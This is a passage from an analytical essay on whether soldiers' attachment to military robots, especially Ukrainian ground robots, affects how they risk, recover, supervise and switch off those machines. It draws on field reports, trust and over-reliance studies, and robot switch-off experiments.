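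The result also depends on how dangerous the route is and how long the crew would wait for a new robot. The figures below are illustrative.

| Job | Chance of loss (q) | Price plus cost of being without it (C + G) | Benefit (B) | Affection needed to hold the robot back (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing a person a 1% risk of death | 30% | $70,000 | $100,000 | over $263,000 |
| Supply run | 30% | $70,000 | $25,000 | over $13,000 |
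| Supply run, with a spare ready (G = 0) | 30% | $20,000 | $25,000 | over $63,000 |
| Supply run on a safer route | 5% | $70,000 | $25,000 | over $430,000 |
| Supply run, with a longer wait for a new robot (G = $80,000) | 30% | $100,000 | $25,000 | none |

In the last case, a crew that felt nothing for its robot would still refuse the run, so scarcity alone can produce reluctance. Scarcity also makes affection more likely to change a crew's decision, because a crew already close to refusing needs little more reason to do so.

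A high price can have the same effect. The Seattle police paid $360,000 for their Spot. At the same 30 percent odds, sending it would cost $123,000 on average, so a squad with no feelings for it would hold it back and let a person take the 1 percent risk. Police robots face far better odds. Still, an army worried about hesitation may gain more from buying cheaper robots than from banning soldiers from naming them.

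Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine bomb technician, wants American forces to have expendable robots instead of "expensive mascots". In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, he recalls driving a Talon robot every day in Afghanistan in 2013. When its radio link failed, the team leader had to disarm the bomb by hand, which the team "desperately tried to avoid". Danger that serious would make any technician protective of a working robot.

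In the simulation where people were 12 percent less likely to endanger a personified robot, losing a robot presumably had the same practical consequences whether or not it was personified, so the difference could reflect affection. Field reports rarely allow such a comparison.

### Cheap, short-lived and scarce

Ukraine now uses ground robots on a far larger scale than American bomb-disposal teams ever did. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Robots at work* (2026), reports 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Mukhina's *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (2026) reports 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day.

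A company commander in the Khartiia Corps, call sign Mathematician, said in August that a robot near Kupiansk survives three or four missions, while in other areas it may last 15 to 20 (NV, 2026). Robots used to last 12 to 15 missions, according to Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (2026). If every mission is equally dangerous, a robot that lasts three or four has a 25 to 33 percent chance of being lost on each one, close to the 30 percent in the example. For a robot that lasts 15 to 20, the chance is 5 to 7 percent.

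Some units lose robots less often. A company in the 92nd Assault Brigade lost two robots in 60 missions, one of them through operator error, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). A company in the 32nd Mechanized Brigade lost 38 in more than 500, as its commander says in RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026).

The $20,000 price in the example is also realistic. Yurii Poritskyi, who runs the manufacturer DevDroid, gave a price of 600,000 to 700,000 hryvnias ($15,800 to $18,400) in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives* (2026). He expects a robot to make seven or eight trips before something hits it. Each delivery of 150 to 200 kilograms therefore costs $2,000 to $2,300 in lost robots, roughly the price of one quadcopter drone. ArmyInform's *They created it — and you can name it* (2026) reports that a National Guard battalion builds its own ground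 robot for about 150,000 hryvnias.

For many units, the wait for a new robot has been a bigger problem than the price. A tax exemption for ground robots expired on 1 January 2026, which in effect raised their cost by 20 percent, and central deliveries stalled. In LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026), Andriy Kushnerov, an acting platoon commander, says his unit went four or five months without new robots. He estimates that a brigade doing normal supply work loses at least one a day, and he knows of brigades that received between two and five in that whole period. Some units have reportedly stolen robots from each other, although another officer doubts this is widespread. Units that do so presumably expect another unit's robot to work as well as their own.

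Total missions kept rising during the shortage, but the number of units taking part also grew, from 117 in January to 230 in May (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). Dividing the ministry's monthly totals by these numbers gives about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit was not sending its robots out more often.

A shortage of robots has changed how Mathematician's company uses them. It has been turning robots armed with machine guns into supply carriers, and he said it has had to give up some fire-support missions because "we don't have enough UGVs". Someone who saw only that the company kept its robots out of a fight might think its soldiers were attached to them.

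Crews also have good reason to prefer a robot they already have. The 92nd Brigade needs about a week to adapt a robot from the factory to conditions at the front, according to CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*. Kushnerov complains that the robots supplied in 2025 came without Starlink, the satellite internet link his unit needs to control them. A new robot is therefore often worse than the old one, and an operator who turns it down may do so because his own works better, not because he is attached to it.

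The army also rewards crews for using their robots. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* (2026) explains that units earn points for supply and evacuation missions and can exchange them for new robots and other equipment. By the middle of 2026, troops had ordered almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots this way, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). A crew that holds back its favourite robot earns fewer points towards the next one, so a modest amount of affection might not show in crews' decisions.

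When a life is clearly at stake, units have been willing to lose one robot after another. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him back alive. If each robot had a one-in-seven chance of succeeding, then under the illustrative figures a crew would have refused to send one only if S exceeded about $1.6 million. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reports a similar, smaller case.

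Affection for robots should be easier to detect in decisions about supply runs, but in Ukraine lives depend on many of those runs too. Poritskyi says soldiers have told him that the men at the front won't survive unless a delivery goes out that day. The mission totals don't show reluctance either, because they include only the runs that units made, not those they turned down.

### "A hunk of iron" and "brothers-in-arms"

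Many Ukrainian soldiers speak of their robots the way Carpenter's technicians did when she asked them for a definition. Reuters visited NC13, a unit that specialises in ground robots for combat, and The Jerusalem Post ran its report in September 2026 as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. The report highlights a remark that robots need no food, no water and no logs for shelters. "Basically, we don't need to feel for them," the speaker adds, and calls the robot "a hunk of iron sent to do the job".

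The remark is mainly about what robots need, so a person could agree with all of it and still have a favourite robot. NC13 is also a poor place to look for favourites, because its mechanics prepare wheeled robots called Hyenas, which carry 20 kilograms of explosives into enemy dugouts and aren't expected to come back.

In the Khartiia Corps, an operator with the call sign Hornet drives supply robots from dozens of kilometres away. He told Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* that "we don't mind" when one is destroyed, because it is "just a piece of metal". When a robot would not leave its trailer, his colleague Demon, who loads the robots and sends them off, called it "quad-bro" and wondered whether he could sweet-talk it into moving. According to Frontliner, he was half joking and speaking partly to the operator. The two men fit the three-factor theory's prediction that someone who watches a robot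 will see more character in it than the person driving it.

Witcher, the officer who built up the 32nd Brigade's robot company, told RBC-Ukraine that its 38 lost robots mean "38 living people". Not every strike on a robot would have killed a soldier, but a commander who counts each lost robot as a life saved has little reason to keep robots out of danger.

There are also signs of affection. Pavlo, who commands a robot unit in the 24th Mechanized Brigade, described an evacuation in which the robot fell into a dam and soldiers from another position carried the wounded man on. In ArmyInform's *Human life is more important than a piece of metal* (2026), he says "it hurts to lose the vehicle when you put your soul into it", but adds at once that a human life matters more. Like Jed, who felt sorry for the "poor little fella", Pavlo seems to have been fond of his robot without doubting its purpose.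 However, he was describing how he felt after an accident, not after choosing to give the robot up.

Some of the names also suggest affection, or at least a sense of humour, such as the 92nd Brigade's "Mr. Hook". The National Guard battalion that built its own robot invited the public to name it in its appeal for support. The soldiers who designed and assembled the robot might well have become attached to it, as You and Robert's participants did to robots they had partly built, but a name chosen by strangers would be poor evidence of that. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, Borys Drozhak, co-founder of the manufacturer RoverTech, calls his robots both "Iron Cossacks", which suggests comrades, and "avatars", which suggests extensions of the soldier.

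The 25th Airborne Brigade went furthest, releasing a video in March 2026 of soldiers bringing back damaged robots near Pokrovsk. It called the robots "our brothers-in-arms on the battlefield" and declared that it does not leave the wounded or damaged behind, according to Litnarovych in *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their “Wounded” Robot Comrade From the Frontline*. This very nearly matches Darling's warning that soldiers might extend "leave no man behind" to robots.

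But the brigade also called the robots "expensive assets" that "still have missions to complete and more lives to save". Its statement therefore appeals to loyalty, price and the need for robots on later missions, and it is hard to tell which of these led the soldiers to go out. The brigade was also writing for the public. Showing the rescue of a "wounded" robot attracts attention, but grieving openly for a machine while its soldiers were dying might cause offence. Official posts and interviews may therefore exaggerate playful affection and hide the more serious kind.

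Attachment probably also depends on how long operators work with a robot. Carpenter's participants grew fond of robots they had used for months. Near Kupiansk, a robot that lasts three or four missions may be gone before anyone has learned its quirks. Ukrainian crews' detachment is therefore weaker evidence of how a team would feel about a robot it keeps for years.

### Going out to fetch a robot

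Ukrainian soldiers in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walk several kilometres under the threat of drone attack to recover robots that have run out of power or got stuck in mud, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. But the crew was new, and one operator, a 54-year-old with the call sign Sid, had been in the army for six months. The day before his first deployment, he learned he would be operating robots, which he had hardly seen except in pictures. He had little time to become attached, but his unit was short of robots and batteries, and soldiers at the front sometimes went days without food or water.

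Witcher says Russian forces disable a robot, or find one that is stuck, and land an explosive drone beside it to ambush the people who come to fetch it. The first time this happened to his unit, the platoon commander insisted on sending a drone to look before any of his men went. It revealed the trap, and the soldiers shot the explosive drone before going to the robot. Another time, they waited two days. When they do go, they drive in fast, attach a cable, cut the robot's track and tow it away.

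One recovery went badly wrong after two robots broke down on the way to a wounded soldier. Witcher went out with two comrades, Swede and Joker, to repair them or bring them back. One robot had wire tangled in a cracked track, and the other had an electronic fault. The men removed the cameras and the costly Starlink equipment and left the robots behind. Then the fog lifted, and their vehicle drove off without them. They came under rocket fire, found the wounded soldier, and eventually walked 15 kilometres to the next village, hiding from drones.

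This does not look like devotion to the robots. The men had gone to repair robots that were on a rescue mission, and they abandoned them once repair was impossible. Johnny 5's team reportedly took home its tattooed parts as mementoes, but Witcher's men took parts they could use again. Witcher says that one Starlink terminal can outlast three robots. When he later suggested that Swede, who had trouble with his legs, stay behind and wait for a vehicle, Swede refused, according to RBC-Ukraine, and insisted of himself and the other two men that "the three of us will leave together".

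A crew can also have a good reason to risk a life for a robot it doesn't care about. Poritskyi says a recovered robot can make five to seven more trips. Suppose no replacement is coming and soldiers would have to make six of those trips themselves, each with a 1 percent risk of death. The six trips carry a total risk of about 6 percent, so fetching the robot at a risk of 3 percent would save lives on average. If the crew already has a working spare, nobody has to make those trips either way, and fetching the robot saves only a $20,000 machine. If a life is valued at $10 million, that justifies a risk of up to 0.2 percent.

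How much risk a robot's replacement cost can justify depends on how the army values a life. Hornet put the value of his own life to the state at 15 million, presumably in hryvnias, and the cost of a robot at about one million. Taken literally, those figures would justify accepting an almost 7 percent risk of his death to save the price of one robot. Hornet clearly doesn't think that way, since he also says the robot is worth nothing compared with a human life. But an army that used his figures to decide on recoveries could lose soldiers retrieving robots even if nobody felt any affection for the machines.

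Practice differs between brigades. Eugene, who commands the 92nd Brigade's robot company, told CEPA that he never sends people within five kilometres of the front if a robot can do the job, and that includes retrieving other robots. The driver of Mr. Hook, a supply robot with a hook welded on, needed several attempts to catch a stranded machine and tow it back. The 93rd Mechanized Brigade uses robots with a pitchfork and a net to retrieve what NextGen Defense calls "wounded comrades", so that mechanics can reuse their motors and electronics.

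The 42nd Brigade's robot company is building another recovery robot, according to Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*. Vivdych (2026), in *A Ukrainian ground robot hauls up to 500 kg*, describes a new model that can also tow broken robots back for repair. A crew would want such machines whether it was fond of its robot or wanted to avoid the cost of replacing it, so they aren't evidence of either motive, but they do let the crew recover its robot without risking anyone.

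People with no tie to a robot have also helped one. In October 2026, a local resident cleared an obstacle from the path of a National Guard robot on a combat mission, at some risk to himself, according to NV's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026). In November, Mukhina reported that two locals on bicycles had stopped to haul a combat robot out of the mud with a rope. They would not have had to pay for a new one either, and probably wanted to help the soldiers who depended on it. A soldier who runs out to a robot may do so for the same reason.

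### With and without a spare

The most useful comparison would be between a crew's choices with and without a spare robot. A spare that the crew has already adapted and learned to drive reduces G to almost nothing. If the crew was holding back because of scarcity, having the spare should lead it to accept less valuable runs and stop walking out to collect broken machines. Affection for a particular robot should remain even when a spare is available.

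Any remaining reluctance would give an estimate of S, the value the crew places on the robot out of affection. In the illustrative case, a crew with a spare and no affection should accept a 30 percent chance of losing a $20,000 robot for any supply run worth more than $6,000. If the crew still refused every run worth less than $15,000, it would be acting as if losing the robot cost $50,000. The extra $30,000 would be the estimate of S, provided that researchers had judged the danger and value of each run correctly.

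Researchers could also look at which of two robots a crew sends down the worst road. A crew that considers only cost should send the older, more worn robot, since it has fewer trips left. A crew attached to that robot might send the newer one instead. But the crew might also choose the newer one because the older robot is better adapted to the front, so researchers would have to test beforehand how well each one works.

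Ukraine's robot shortage offers a natural experiment because deliveries stalled partly over a lapse in tax law, which had nothing to do with how crews felt about their robots. LB.ua reports that the manufacturer Tencore donated 26 robots to six brigades in April 2026. Researchers could check whether those brigades began to accept riskier or less urgent runs than brigades still waiting. They would also need to compare each brigade with its own record from before the donation, since Tencore may have chosen brigades that already used robots well.

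To tell affection from replacement cost, researchers would need a record of the requests that crews turned down and why, as well as the missions they carried out. Many refusals would have nothing to do with affection or a scarcity of robots. For example, Sid's crew can wait six to eight hours for a battery to charge while requests pile up.

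## Do bonds weaken supervision of a machine?

A crew can protect its robot too much, for example by turning down a worthwhile supply run to spare it, or trust it too much, by acting on its reports without checking them. Either error can occur without the other. A soldier who would run into gunfire for a robot may still double-check everything it reports, and someone who feels nothing for it may accept its reports because checking is tedious.

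Over-reliance, or believing a machine too much, becomes a serious risk when software interprets what the machine's cameras see. Suppose a robot searches roads for bombs and one in 200 of its "all clear" reports is wrong. If driving on after a wrong report carries a 10 percent risk of a death, and the army again values a life at $10 million, acting on an unchecked report costs $5,000 on average. A second look that would catch the error is worth up to that much. An operator who feels that the robot would never let the crew down may act as if only one report in 20,000 were wrong, so the second look seems worth only $50.

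The cost of replacing a robot can make a crew protective of it without any affection, but that cost gives the crew no reason to believe a wrong report. Reliability could explain that trust without attachment. When a robot has been right for months, its crew grows fond of it and also has good reason to trust it, so a fond crew may check its reports less because the robot is reliable, not because of the attachment.

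### How fondness could turn into belief

Attachment could lead to over-reliance by turning performance trust into moral trust. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire that measures both. Its original version has four components, and people rate a robot on four words or phrases for each. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists all 16.

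| Kind of trust | Component | What people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | consistent, predictable, reliable, someone you can count on |
| Performance | Capable | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Sincere | genuine, authentic, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Ethical | principled, respectable, ethical, has integrity |

A crew whose robot has found bombs for months will rate it as reliable and capable. If the robot has also taken blasts that would otherwise have hit one of them, they may feel grateful and start to see its work as loyalty. They would then expect it to warn them when something is wrong, as a friend would.

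Moral trust is a problem because it extends to more situations than performance trust. A crew that trusts a robot to find metal bombs on dry roads can still doubt it on a wet road or with a plastic bomb. But a crew that trusts it like an honest friend expects it to be honest in all conditions. Software can be wrong without being dishonest, so the crew can't infer from the robot's supposed sincerity that it will recognise a new kind of bomb.

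The research on the questionnaire fits this account. Malle and Ullman report that scores on the components tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.50. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), a study with 798 participants, the results best fitted two broad kinds of trust, one in a robot that is reliable and capable and the other in one that is ethical and sincere. People therefore distinguish performance from morals, but a robot that scores well on one will probably score well on the other. Neither result shows that fondness causes the scores to move together.

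Malle and Ullman also let people answer "Does Not Fit" for any item, and people choose this more often for simple robots, especially with the moral words. This option could show when an operator begins to trust a robot morally, for example if he says in January that "sincere" does not fit his robot and in June gives it a high score for sincerity. A later version of the questionnaire adds benevolence as a fifth component, which may be closest to what a crew feels towards a robot that was blown up in a teammate's place. However, *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the questionnaire's developers validated it on written descriptions of robots, so it may not work as well for people who deal with real ones.

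### Three months with a robot adviser

Few experiments give people time to form a bond with a machine before testing its influence on them. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a field study that did. For three months, 62 US military cadets, aged 19 on average, worked with an adviser during a course in military strategy. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them to a robot with a human-like face and 21 to a human. In simulated command exercises, both advisers did the same work, such as gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

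At the end, the cadets had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war, choosing from five options. Option 1 sacrificed all the soldiers to save all the civilians, option 5 did the reverse, and the three in between divided the deaths. Each cadet first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which pointed to option 5, and they chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, which pointed to option 1, and they chose a third time.

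After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer (48.8 percent), as did 10 of the 21 with a human one (47.6 percent). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed it again after the opposite advice. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer, and 14 ended with a different one.

The robot seems to have been about as persuasive as the human, although with groups this small the true difference could be around 25 percentage points in either direction. But the study does not show that a bond caused the influence. The researchers did not measure attachment, and no cadets received the same advice from a robot they had just met. All the cadets who reconsidered their answers had received advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked twice. The researchers say it is unclear how much the three months mattered, and one cadet with a human adviser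 could not remember who the adviser was.

The second change of mind is also hard to interpret, because cadets who moved back towards sparing civilians may have been returning to their own values or following the adviser again. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, so it is impossible to tell from the results which explanation is right.

The cadets' written comments are more informative about moral trust. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another found the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. At least some cadets still distinguished performance trust from moral trust after three months with a robot that had a face and talked. The dilemma had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake, and a test of over-reliance would need a machine that is sometimes demonstrably wrong.

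### A robot that says "Hooray"

Becker, Rueda and colleagues (2023) found in *The Emotional Dilemma* that a robot that showed emotions gained less trust than one that didn't, which we might not expect if warm feelings towards a robot led people to trust it. They analysed the choices of 41 people who each played 16 rounds of a coin game with a humanoid robot. In each round, the person and the robot secretly entrusted each other with between one and ten coins. Each then either kept the other's coins or returned them, in which case the giver received double. The robot returned the coins in every round except the eighth.

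With 20 of the participants, the robot reacted to their choices with happy or sad faces, gestures and exclamations such as "Hooray!" With the other 21, it stayed neutral. People entrusted an average of 6.38 coins to the emotional robot and 6.88 to the neutral one. They returned the emotional robot's coins in 71 percent of rounds, compared with 82 percent for the neutral robot. They found the emotional robot more alive, but it made them more anxious.

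Half a coin is a small difference, and Becker and colleagues seem to have treated every round as an independent observation, although one person's choices in different rounds are related. The evidence is therefore weaker than their significance tests suggest. A robot's display of emotion also differs from a person's attachment to it, and these players had only just met the robot. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whatever makes a machine seem more alive also makes people trust it. Participants who considered the robot more intelligent did entrust it with more coins.

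### Over-reliance on a stranger

People can rely on a machine far too much without feeling any bond with it. The classic demonstration is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, a 2016 paper by Paul Robinette and colleagues. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment. The researchers asked volunteers, mostly students, to follow a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the conference room door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

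All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it get lost. In follow-up tests, only mistakes during the emergency itself made people question its directions. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The participants had known the robot for only minutes, so attachment can't explain why they followed it. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also considered less alarming explanations. The participants may have known they weren't in real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

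Alan Wagner, one of Robinette's co-authors, later worked on a study with higher imagined stakes. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had people play a drone operator. They saw images for less than a second each, with a symbol marking each one as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which symbol had gone with one of the images, and a robot gave its opinion before they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

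In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their judgment 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in these cases fell from about 72 percent to 54 percent. In an online experiment with 423 people, they reversed it 67.3 percent of the time. The robot's human-likeness made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 percent of their judgments when an expressive humanoid disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Participants were more likely to give way if they considered the robot intelligent, so its perceived competence seems to have mattered more than how human it looked.

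A newer experiment with future officers found much less over-reliance. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point only seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). A "team member", either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer.

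When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for 702 university-educated young people from nine countries. (The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, include trials in which the AI was right.) The cadets were apparently responding to evidence of performance. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

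Military education may have made the cadets more careful, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, and may have differed from them in other ways.

The task probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Cadets looking at the easier pictures could compare the aircraft with a guide and see who was right. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a brief image. If so, an operator's reliance on a robot will depend heavily on whether he has another way to check, such as a second camera. An operator who is fond of the robot but has a clear view of the road may catch more errors than an indifferent one who sees only its report.

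### What officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and described the results in an article for Modern War Institute. Each officer read nine randomly varied scenarios about a new AI-enhanced technology in a war and rated how much they would trust it as a partner. They trusted it more if it was precise, if humans supervised it and if it was used for nonlethal purposes. They also gave weight to civilian casualties, the protection of their own forces, mission success and compliance with international law. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from a strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

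Nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities took the survey the following month. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. The West Point cadets in Kahn's study, however, disagreed on balance that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

Lushenko's officers were not a representative sample, and they were judging imaginary systems. Their answers suggest that officers initially judge a machine by performance and rules rather than affection, but don't show how they would judge it after working with it for a year. Distrust doesn't guarantee close supervision either. In another article, Lushenko (2023) points out that American officers may approve military AI even when they don't trust it. An officer who approves a system despite doubts might check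 it closely or might leave the checking to someone else.

### Does human language mislead commanders?

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2023) that the danger begins with the words people use. He says that describing a machine as "ethical", "intelligent" or "responsible" suggests that it can reason morally or feel compassion. Commanders may then treat its statistical outputs like human judgments, and mistake speed and accuracy for tactical competence. They become complacent in tasks such as finding targets, feel less responsible for what happens, and can blame the machine when something goes wrong.

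Johnson cites an American defence advisory board, which concluded that treating uncrewed systems as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". This warning about language is sensible, because a commander who asks whether a robot is ethical may forget to ask who set the threshold at which it identifies a person as a target.

But the evidence that such language makes soldiers careless is thin. Johnson relies mainly on research outside the military and concedes that the evidence linking anthropomorphism to riskier behaviour and accidents is "anecdotal". He does not think it justifies banning human-like design, and recommends training soldiers in its benefits and risks. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, illustrates complacency with drivers who drove faster and closer to the car in front when they had anti-lock brakes. People don't think of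 anti-lock brakes as a person, so the example shows that trust in performance can make people careless on its own. Similarly, Holbrook's plain text box was almost as harmful as the humanoid.

Johnson also suggests that treating AI as a trustworthy agent can lead people to form "inappropriate attachments" to it. That would make attachment a result of trust instead of its cause. If he is right, a crew that is fond of its robot may well be relying on it too much, but making the crew less fond of it would not necessarily reduce that reliance.

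Feeling close to a machine could instead make an operator feel more responsible for it. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) compares the operator of an autonomous weapon with a Marine company commander, who can't control everything a Marine does once deployed but still feels responsible for it. Alexander, a US Navy officer, worries that operators who feel this way could suffer moral injury, lasting distress from taking part in something they believe is wrong, if the machine kills unlawfully. His argument is theoretical, but if it is correct, an operator who expects to feel guilty has a strong reason to watch the machine closely.

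### Questioning a teammate

One reply to Johnson is that people don't believe everything their teammates tell them. A sergeant can like a young soldier and still ask how the soldier knows the road is clear. Operators who see a robot as a teammate might be encouraged to question it in the same way, while those who see it as an instrument may accept its output without question, as they would a thermometer reading.

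Military ideas about command give this reply some support. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes machines as moving "from tools to teammates", while the human's role shifts from controlling every action to commanding. A commander sets the purpose and limits, monitors progress, and keeps authority and accountability. In the Australian doctrine the paper uses, trust depends on competence at the assigned task. A robot in such a team would be a subordinate whose work someone has to inspect. Wood's handler model, which would have soldiers try to trick a system during its training, rests on a similar idea.

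Kahn's cadets showed that people can overrule an adviser that researchers call a team member. But the researchers called all the advisers team members, so the results can't show whether calling them tools would have made the cadets more or less careful.

Questioning a machine also has its limits. A soldier who hears "are you sure?" may remember that the light was bad, but a program that analyses the same picture again may repeat its mistake and, if it can talk, give a fluent explanation for it. The crew can check the robot's report better by driving the robot round to another angle or comparing the report with a drone's. Correcting the robot is harder still, because the crew may be unable to change the software and have to rely on the developer. The teammate idea improves supervision only if the crew has the time, equipment and authority to act on its doubts.

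### Counting missed errors

None of these studies measured both attachment to a machine and the errors people failed to catch. An experiment could measure both by extending the proposed test of whether crews spare a favourite robot, which compares a team's own robot with an identical one the team has used just as much. Both robots would run the same software, so the team would know equally well where each was likely to fail.

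Besides measuring attachment, the researchers would give the operators Malle and Ullman's questionnaire about both robots. They would then plant errors at the same rate in both robots' reports. Some errors should be false alarms, and others should be missed bombs. Kahn's experiment could test only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act when a machine gave no warning. In bomb disposal, a missing warning may be the greater danger, because nothing prompts the crew to look again.

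The researchers should record whether the operator opened the raw camera feed, how long he looked and whether he caught the error. They should also count the correct reports he rejected, since an operator who doubts everything will catch every error but make no use of a reliable robot. Kahn and colleagues tried to count both kinds of mistake, and reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials. They meant to include only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet, but their total of 516 is close to the 524 expected if they had included every easier picture with an AI adviser. They therefore seem to have counted cadets who were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answers as having rejected correct advice. A new experiment should score agreements separately.

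If operators missed more errors from their own robot than from its twin, and had also come to rate it as more sincere, this would be good evidence that a bond weakens supervision through moral trust. If they missed many errors from both, the problem would be ordinary over-reliance, and discouraging names and decorations would not help. Operators might instead catch more errors from their own robot, if fondness made them watch it more closely, as a good handler watches a dog.

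The experiment would need thousands of reports. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 10 to 15 percent, the researchers would need to plant about 680 errors in each robot's reports. The errors would also have to be rare, because a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people over-rely more on an aid that is consistently very accurate than on one whose accuracy varies. If 5 percent of reports were wrong, the researchers would need at least 13,600 reports from each robot, or about 270 for each of 50 operators. An army could collect that many over several months by planting errors in routine training.

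## Do people hesitate to switch a robot off?

Operators have to stop a robot when they notice it doing something dangerous, and power it down at the end of a shift. They may also have to shut it down for good one day. They might put off any of these if it felt like harming the robot. Since 2007, researchers have studied this hesitation by asking volunteers to switch off a robot they have just met.

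### A dial that erased a personality

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues recruited 49 people, most of them associated with Eindhoven University of Technology. Each played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a talking robot 38 centimetres tall that could make facial expressions. The robot suggested which colours to pick, giving clever suggestions to some participants and poor ones to others. It either asked kindly whether it could make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

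Participants had read that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. After the game, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off. The robot, which the experimenter controlled from another room, then begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as participants turned the dial and sped up again if they turned it back.

After Bartneck and colleagues excluded 11 people because of a software error and other irregularities, all of the remaining 38 switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds with a clever, agreeable robot, 17.7 with an agreeable but poor one, 15.3 with a clever but disagreeable one, and 11.8 with a poor, disagreeable one. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so people spent almost all of this time listening to the robot or making up their minds.

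Each group had only 8 to 11 people, so the estimates are rough. The slowest group took about 23 seconds longer than the fastest, but the true difference could be anywhere from 3 to 42 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care.

They took the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as partly alive, because otherwise switching it off "would not matter". But people can be reluctant to erase something useful without thinking that it is alive, and the clever robot was more useful. Bartneck later told Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* that people hesitate particularly if the robot would lose its memory or personality. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because everyone had read the same warning. (The magazine also says that a scientist forced the participants to switch the robot off. In fact they were alone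 with it, and nobody pressed them after the first instruction.)

### "Please do not switch me off!"

In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants, and was polite but businesslike with others.

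The experimenter then announced over loudspeakers that the data would take some time to save, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For 43 participants, Nao responded by crying out "Please do not switch me off!" and saying it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on (30 percent), compared with one of the 42 whose robot said nothing (2 percent).

The robot's earlier manner made no reliable difference to this choice. Electronics360 reports that eight of the 13 had dealt with the businesslike robot and five with the chatty one. Among people who switched off a robot that objected, those with the businesslike robot waited 14.4 seconds on average and those with the chatty one 6.2 seconds. When the robot stayed silent, the averages were 4.3 seconds for the businesslike robot and 5.1 for the chatty one. Times for the businesslike robot that objected varied so much that a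 few very slow people may have raised the average considerably.

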